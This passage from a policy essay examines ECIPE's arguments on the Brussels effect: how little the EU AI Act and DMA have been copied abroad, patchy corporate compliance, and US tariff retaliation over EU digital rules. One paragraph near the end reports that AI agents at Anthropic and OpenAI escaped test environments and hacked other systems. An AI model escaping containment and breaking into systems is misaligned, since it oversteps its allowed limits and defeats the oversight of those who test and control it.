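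*How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), calls the adoption of EU-style digital rules "mandatory" and a form of "regulatory imperialism". That is hard to reconcile with Brazil's change of course, which fits the signalling effect better because Brazil gave up the EU's text but kept the idea of setting rules for platforms in advance. ECIPE's brief lists the German and British laws among those the DMA inspired. For Germany this is doubtful, since its law took effect in January 2021, some 20 months before the EU adopted the DMA, and may have influenced the DMA instead.

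Brazil's case also shows a tension in ECIPE's advice. Bauer and colleagues urge governments outside the EU to fit competition rules to local conditions, as Brazil is trying to do. But the better each country does this, the more their laws will differ, and ECIPE objects to those differences too.

### Who has copied the AI Act

In a footnote to their 2024 paper, Bauer and Pandya wrote that the AI Act would "very likely serve as a template" for other countries, because no other AI law existed as a benchmark. They also mentioned the view that technology companies might adopt it as their global standard.

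Many researchers had similar expectations. In 2022, GovAI's *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* tentatively forecast that parts of the EU AI Act would influence companies and foreign governments, while Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* expected a more limited effect. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, thought a Brussels effect likely. The Act treats AI much like a product that needs a safety check, and they feared that countries copying it would also copy its weak protection of fundamental rights. Almada (2025) later saw good reasons, in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, to doubt that the Act would become a global standard.

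By then there was some evidence. Anda Bologa of CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, surveyed other countries' AI laws in 2025 and found few that resembled the EU's:

- Peru had passed two AI laws along EU lines, but analysts doubted that it could enforce them.
- Brazil and Canada had drafted similar laws and passed neither. Brazil's Senate had approved its bill in late 2024, after lobbying by industry had weakened it.
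- Norway was adopting the Act itself. As a member of the European Economic Area, however, it takes on most single-market law by treaty.
- South Korea had passed a law that shares the EU's vocabulary of risk and transparency but does not require outside audits. Its fines stop at about €21,000, while the EU's can reach 7 percent of worldwide turnover.
- Britain, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and Switzerland had chosen lighter or more specific rules.

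This record is weak evidence that EU rules serve as a template. It also fits poorly with the signalling effect, under which governments are supposed to copy the EU's willingness to restrict even when they reject the text of its laws. South Korea comes closest, since it adopted the EU's concepts and changed the details, but its law is much milder. The other six considered the EU's example and decided against it.

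Crum's explanation is that, apart from its bans, the Act contains few concrete rules that another parliament could copy. It mostly prescribes procedures and leaves standards bodies, companies and officials to work out technical standards later. It also divides supervision between national authorities, for high-risk uses, and a central AI Office, for general-purpose models. He expects governments to borrow selectively from one another as they learn what works, with the EU as one source of ideas among several. Political scientists call this process experimentalist governance.

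National ambition is another obstacle. In *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, Mok observes that countries now want AI models trained on their own languages, their own successful AI companies and control over their own data, which are all aims of digital sovereignty. Bauer and Pandya warn that the EU's talk of autonomy encourages other countries to seek it too. If they are right, that talk makes the EU's rules harder to export.

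### Whether companies apply the Act worldwide

Companies could still spread the Act without help from governments. The most recent evidence comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation's data on 2,973 companies around the world. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that 47 percent of the companies that cite the Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU. The foundation calls this evidence of a Brussels effect, though not yet a broad one.

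That percentage represents a small number of companies. Only 13 percent of the sample had a formal framework for governing AI, 53 percent of those companies cited the Act, and 47 percent of the companies citing it were from outside the EU. That comes to about 96 companies, or 3 percent of the sample. American companies made up 35 percent of this group, the largest share of any country.

Some of these companies may cite the Act only because it binds foreign companies that sell in the EU. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, warns against confusing this legal reach with other meanings of the Brussels effect. Under Bradford's de facto effect, an American company would treat customers in Texas the same way as customers in Germany, but the survey did not measure whether companies do this. Companies can also cite a law without following it. Thomson Reuters reports that 72 percent of companies in the same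 dataset do not assess their AI's impact.

Crum doubts that most companies will need a single worldwide standard, because AI products are easy to divide by market. A carmaker can install one AI system in the cars it sells in Europe and another elsewhere, and many phone apps already differ by country. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, notes that some American firms responded to earlier EU laws by changing only their European services. But it suggests that separate systems for governing AI may be too complicated and risky for global companies.

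Crum's argument is weaker for large general-purpose models, which cost so much to train that a developer has good reason to sell the same one everywhere. If EU rules lead the developer to test that model for dangerous abilities, users in other countries benefit too. Hajdari reports that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have voluntarily aligned with parts of the EU's code of practice for such models to keep access to the European market.

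Compliance is patchy even here. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found only one of the public training data summaries required by the Act from a Chinese provider, MiniMax, and none from DeepSeek or Alibaba. The best downloadable models are Chinese, so the Act has had little visible influence on an important part of the market.

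### Whether the Brussels effect is fading

ECIPE expects Europe's influence to shrink along with its economy. Bauer and Pandya cite a 2017 forecast by the consultancy PwC that Europe's share of world GDP will fall to 9 percent by 2050, a figure Bauer and Erixon also cite. Bauer and Pandya argue that Europe must become more innovative and productive if it wants to keep shaping global rules.

The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025) gives the opposing case. Zach Meyers, who wrote it and has since moved to CERRE, argues that the causes of the effect remain "relatively undiminished". The important factor for a foreign company is how much it sells in Europe, and the EU takes about 30 percent of the world's services imports, a share that has grown since 2012. Digital companies are also less able than manufacturers to avoid European rules. A manufacturer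 that leaves Europe can ship its goods to another market, but an online service is usually available in other markets already, so it loses its European revenue if it leaves.

He is right that GDP is a poor measure of this kind of power. PwC's forecast also adjusts for price differences between countries, which gives poorer economies more weight, whereas a company deciding whether to leave Europe looks at its actual revenue there. But the 30 percent figure is also flawed, because it covers all services, from tourism to transport, and includes what the Irish subsidiaries of American companies pay their parent companies. His figures for Meta and Apple, which earn 22 and 24 percent of their revenue in Europe, are more relevant, although Apple's "Europe" includes India, the Middle East and Africa. Even with a generous discount for that, few companies would give up such a market to avoid ordinary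 compliance costs.

However, a company can make a separate version of its product for Europe instead of leaving or following EU rules everywhere. The Centre for European Reform lists several that did. Meta offers paid, ad-free versions of Facebook and Instagram only in Europe. Google changed its shopping results only in Europe after an antitrust case. Apple held back AI features from European customers. But Apple gave up its own iPhone connector worldwide after the EU required a common charger. Making two kinds of phone would have been expensive, while a website can show different pages to different visitors at little cost. The ease of dividing digital products therefore threatens the Brussels effect more than falling GDP does, and it would remain a problem even if Europe's economy grew quickly.

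Meyers thinks foreign governments copy EU laws mainly because the laws have a reputation for being well made. He thinks the EU is damaging this reputation by passing more than a hundred digital laws in recent years, often in a hurry. ECIPE would agree about that.

The EU is now revising some of those laws. Funcas warned that postponing key parts of the AI Act would weaken the EU, and Cseres asks what countries with their own versions of EU laws should do now that the EU is simplifying the originals. If they keep their laws as they are, even close copies will differ more from the EU's rules. The lighter EU rules that ECIPE has long called for will then add to the fragmentation it complains about.

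## Friction with the United States and ECIPE's alternative

ECIPE's economists also warn that EU digital rules damage relations with the United States. Events since 2025 partly support this warning. President Trump has repeatedly threatened tariffs over EU digital laws, but the largest tariff proposal of late 2026 is based on a complaint about factories. ECIPE wants Europe to open its markets and write common rules with other democracies, which works best if the US government is willing to take part.

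### How a digital rule can lead to a tariff

The DMA falls mainly on American companies because they own most of the platforms large enough to count as gatekeepers. If Washington decides that the law is a trade barrier, it can respond with tariffs on European goods, which would be paid by carmakers, winegrowers and others who usually had no part in the dispute. Goods are where the US has the most leverage. According to Eurostat, it ran a €197 billion deficit with the EU in goods in 2024 and a €148 billion surplus in services.

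Bauer and Pandya described only part of this chain in 2024. They criticised the EU's weak regulatory cooperation with the US and cited complaints that María Pagán, the deputy US Trade Representative, made at a World Trade Organization review of EU trade policy. As an example of retaliation, they described how one government's subsidies for an industry lead others to respond with their own subsidies and import barriers.

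Pagán complained mostly about the EU's procedures for notifying new rules, its chemicals law, its treatment of American farm products and wine, its technical standards and its customs administration. Her only plainly digital complaint was about the EUCS, the draft cloud certification scheme. She spoke for the Biden administration, so American discontent with EU rules predates Trump's second term. But in Bauer and Pandya's account, she promised further collaboration and asked for consultation, a much more cooperative approach than the one that followed.

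### The 2025 deal

Trump and von der Leyen reached a trade deal in July 2025. It averted a 30 percent US tariff on EU goods and European countermeasures against up to €93 billion of American exports, according to Covington's *US-EU trade framework outcome and next steps* (2026). The two sides published the details on 21 August as a framework agreement, which capped US tariffs on most EU goods at 15 percent.

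The framework settled little about digital policy. Both sides promised to "address unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU confirmed that it would not make large online services pay telecoms companies for carrying their traffic. The text contained no commitment on the DMA, the AI Act or national taxes on digital services. The Commission said EU digital rules had not been up for negotiation. Later that month, Trump threatened "additional tariffs" on countries with digital taxes or regulations that he thought harmed American companies.

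*The New Containment Doctrine*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that the administration's urgency comes partly from a belief that the Brussels effect is accelerating. If so, Washington wants to stop EU rules from spreading as well as to protect its companies in Europe. The signalling effect that ECIPE describes could then harm Europe diplomatically even if few countries copy EU laws, as long as American officials think many will.

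European politicians also linked trade to digital rules. At the end of 2025, the European Parliament was considering conditions on the EU's tariff cuts, including that the US accept EU digital rules, according to Modern Diplomacy's *The Year of Living Dangerously* (2025).

### Section 301 and the Google fine

Early in 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers. The administration then turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs if the US Trade Representative finds that a foreign practice is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens American commerce. Bruegel reported that the Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, planned to investigate digital taxes and discrimination against American technology companies. In Bruegel's view, tariffs over these issues would breach the 2025 deal.

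In April 2026, the EU and the US were negotiating a dialogue that would give the US a say in how the EU carried out its digital rules, though Brussels insisted that the rules themselves were not negotiable, according to Table.Media's *Digital Regulation* (2026). ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) quotes Greer as saying that the two sides were discussing the DMA "really for the first time ever".

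In June, Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on imports from EU countries that planned new digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. Feng Difan (2026) reports in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that he made a similar threat against French wine and champagne over a 3 percent tax that France has collected from large technology companies since 2019.

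On 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA. It found that Google had favoured its own shopping, hotel and other services in search results, and had restricted app developers from telling users about cheaper offers outside its app store. Greer objected that the EU's fines on Google now came to more than 2 percent of the EU budget. The next day Trump announced a Section 301 investigation (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). A few days earlier, American lawmakers had asked for an investigation covering the DMA and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on platforms and online content (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026).

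Proposals for retaliation went well beyond technology. ITIF, which has technology sponsors, advised against blanket tariffs because they would hurt American producers. In *Trump admin is right to use Section 301* (2026), it suggested selective measures, such as tariffs on luxury goods. Greer's office has named European service companies that benefit from access to the US market, including the software company SAP, the delivery group DHL and the French AI developer Mistral, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. Retaliation against Mistral would hit one of the companies that supporters of digital sovereignty most want to see grow.

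The Tech Sovereignty Package of June 2026 gave Washington another possible grievance. The law firm Steptoe warned in *The EU's upcoming tech sovereignty regulations could further disrupt US-EU trade negotiations* that the plans could worsen the dispute. Steptoe also estimated that complying with the DMA and the Digital Services Act costs American companies up to $50 billion a year. That estimate is only as reliable as its assumption that they spend 2 percent of their worldwide revenue on compliance. Trump's threats in June and July concerned digital taxes and the Google fine, neither of which was part of the package.

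### The dispute at the end of 2026

The most direct link between digital rules and other exports came in October. Penfrat (2026) quotes a POLITICO report, based on two people with knowledge of the matter, that the US would not lower tariffs on European steel and a range of other goods unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the DMA, which affects matters such as how Google ranks hotels.

The larger American move has a different official reason, "structural excess capacity", meaning subsidised factory output that undercuts American manufacturers. On 25 November, Greer's office proposed tariffs on 14 economies, including the EU (Stan, *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU*, 2026). The rate for EU goods would be 15 percent, and comments are due by 5 January 2027 (Financial News, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*, 2026).

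The list matters for ECIPE's warning because it includes Switzerland, Japan and Bangladesh, whose digital laws have little in common with the EU's. Thompson Hine's *USTR initiates Section 301 investigations* (2026) explains that the administration began these investigations to replace its struck-down tariffs. The proposed European rate equals the ceiling in the 2025 deal. Europe would probably have faced most of this tariff even without the DMA. The digital rules seem to matter more for whether Washington grants exemptions and how secure any deal is.

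European leaders have become less cautious. On 27 November, Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), citing Politico, described them as open to a fight with Trump over a digital tax. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The AI Act lets the Commission fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. However, The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests.

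A fine could provoke the same response as Google's fine did. But the US government would find it harder to call these cases discriminatory, because they concern break-ins that the companies themselves disclosed.

### Whom ECIPE blames

ECIPE's writers criticise both US tariffs and EU digital rules. In *Trade Retaliation* (2025), Erixon wrote of a "Trump tariff assault" and called the EU's early response of seeking talks while preparing countermeasures "reasonably calm". In a guest article for ECIPE, *Five priorities if Trump's trade war goes digital*, Berggren, an adviser at Sweden's National Board of Trade, saw no logic in how the Trump administration had calculated its tariffs but still favoured closer digital integration with the US. Also in 2025, Bauer, Pandya and Sharma continued to criticise the DMA and laws modelled on it.

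ITIF objects to the same EU laws but supports using Section 301 against them. ECIPE does not, because it favors free trade and sees a retaliatory tariff, such as one on French wine, as another trade barrier.

### ECIPE's alternative

Bauer and Pandya want EU member states to start by removing barriers to each other's goods and services, harmonising their laws and simplifying their taxes. Where all 27 cannot agree, they want a smaller group of willing countries to go ahead. The EU treaties already allow groups of at least nine to do this, and most member states share a common patent as a result. Coalitions can move faster, but until the others join, a company faces one set of rules inside the group and another outside it, which is the fragmentation ECIPE wants to reduce.

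Bauer and Pandya want companies to lead the development of technical standards through international bodies. Their model is mobile communications, where shared standards helped the industry grow across borders. This approach suits engineering questions, such as how two cloud services exchange data. It is less useful for the DMA, because no technical standard can settle how much Google may favour its own services.

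ECIPE also proposes a "strategic free trade and technology alliance" of market-oriented democracies, and suggests the OECD or the G20 as its basis. The OECD is a plausible starting point, but the G20 is a strange choice for an alliance of democracies because it includes China and Russia.

The most practical of their proposals is mutual recognition, in which countries accept each other's rules as good enough without making them identical. Suppose a company in Seoul makes software that ranks job applicants. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, the company will have to manage the system's risks, document how it works, make human oversight possible and declare that it meets EU requirements before selling it in Germany. It must also obey South Korea's own AI law. Mutual recognition could work like this:

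1. The EU and South Korea compare their laws and agree that both protect job applicants well enough, even though the details differ.
2. The company follows Korean law, and Korean officials supervise it.
3. Germany lets the company sell its software on that basis, and South Korea does the same for German companies.
4. If the software turns out to reject women unfairly, German officials ask their Korean counterparts to act. The EU can suspend the arrangement if they do not.

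Under mutual recognition, a company avoids a second set of paperwork, and both parliaments keep their own laws. This also eases the tension in ECIPE's advice to Brazil and other countries, because different rules then need not be expensive.

The first step is hard because the EU would have to trust a Korean law with much weaker penalties than its own, and companies might move their legal base to wherever the rules are easiest. Congress has passed no comparable AI law, so to recognise US rules the EU would have to accept general American anti-discrimination law as a substitute.

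The EU lets personal data flow freely to countries it considers to have adequate protection, a one-sided form of recognition that has been difficult to maintain with the US. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two such arrangements with the US, in 2015 and 2020, largely because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection.

### Whether to trade digital rules for lower tariffs

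*The EU must keep digital policy off the table* (Meyers, 2025), written for the Centre for European Reform, gives three reasons why Brussels should not offer to soften its digital rules if they provoke US tariffs.

- Britain's concessions were smaller than they looked. It renamed its AI Safety Institute and delayed an AI bill, but kept its digital services tax.
- Concessions bought little. Britain still got a 10 percent tariff, and Trump threatened Canada with higher tariffs after it had withdrawn its digital tax.
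- Trump is too unpredictable for any deal to be sure to last.

Later events have weakened part of this argument. Meyers thought technology was not especially high on Trump's list of priorities, because the DMA fines on Apple and Meta in 2025 had not seemed to attract his attention. A year later, Trump responded to the Google fine within a day. The third reason has held up better, since new threats followed the 2025 deal within weeks.

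Aslak Berg, also of the Centre for European Reform, objects on principle, arguing that Washington is making access to its market depend on other countries' obedience to American preferences. Benzinga's *Trump targets EU digital taxes with 100% tariff threat* (2026) quotes him as saying that the EU "cannot accept" this precedent. A government that gives up one law to escape a tariff shows that threats work, and has no guarantee that the next demand will be smaller.

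ECIPE's partial answer is that Bauer and Pandya recommended lighter rules in 2024, before Trump returned to office, because they thought Europe itself would gain. Meyers also wants the EU to reform its digital laws for its own benefit, and thinks a little deregulation might help it. He disagrees with Bauer and Pandya about the DMA, which he considers imperfect but potentially useful to European innovators.

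The bigger problem for ECIPE is timing, because American pressure makes the reforms it wants harder to defend. If the Commission softened the DMA now, even for purely European reasons, steelmakers, voters and Washington would all see a concession. The pressure also strengthens the policy ECIPE opposes. In *Digital sovereignty* (2026), Burwell and Propp found that American hostility had so far accelerated the EU's efforts to depend less on Silicon Valley.

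### An alliance without Washington

The proposed alliance also needs willing members. ITIF, which wants the EU to change course, notes that the two most recent attempts at transatlantic cooperation, a trade agreement and the Trade and Technology Council, both failed after many meetings. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust*, finds the two sides gradually moving closer on AI governance and children's safety online, even as trust between them collapses. He traces the turning point for European officials to Trump's attempt in early 2026 to annex Greenland. That dispute had nothing to do with technology, so better digital rules would not repair the damage.

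Bini Smaghi (2026) argues in *Trump's Tariffs Are About Power, Not Trade* that Washington sees EU digital taxes and regulation as a challenge to American technological power. If he is right, mutual recognition offers the administration little, because it would lower companies' costs but leave Europe free to regulate those companies. Velliet (2026), in *Trump II and digital governance*, sees US pressure, including entry bans and threats of export controls, as a reason for Europe to pursue digital sovereignty faster.

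Europe could start with Japan, South Korea, Canada and Britain, since Bauer and Pandya's proposal does not require every democracy to join at once. But this would be a much smaller project than the common rules with the US that Bauer and Erixon called for in 2020. In 2024 the US supplied 45 percent of the EU's imports of services that can be delivered online, a category that includes consulting and the use of intellectual property. An alliance without the US would leave out that trade, though it could help European customers find suppliers that are not subject to American orders like the one that cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026.
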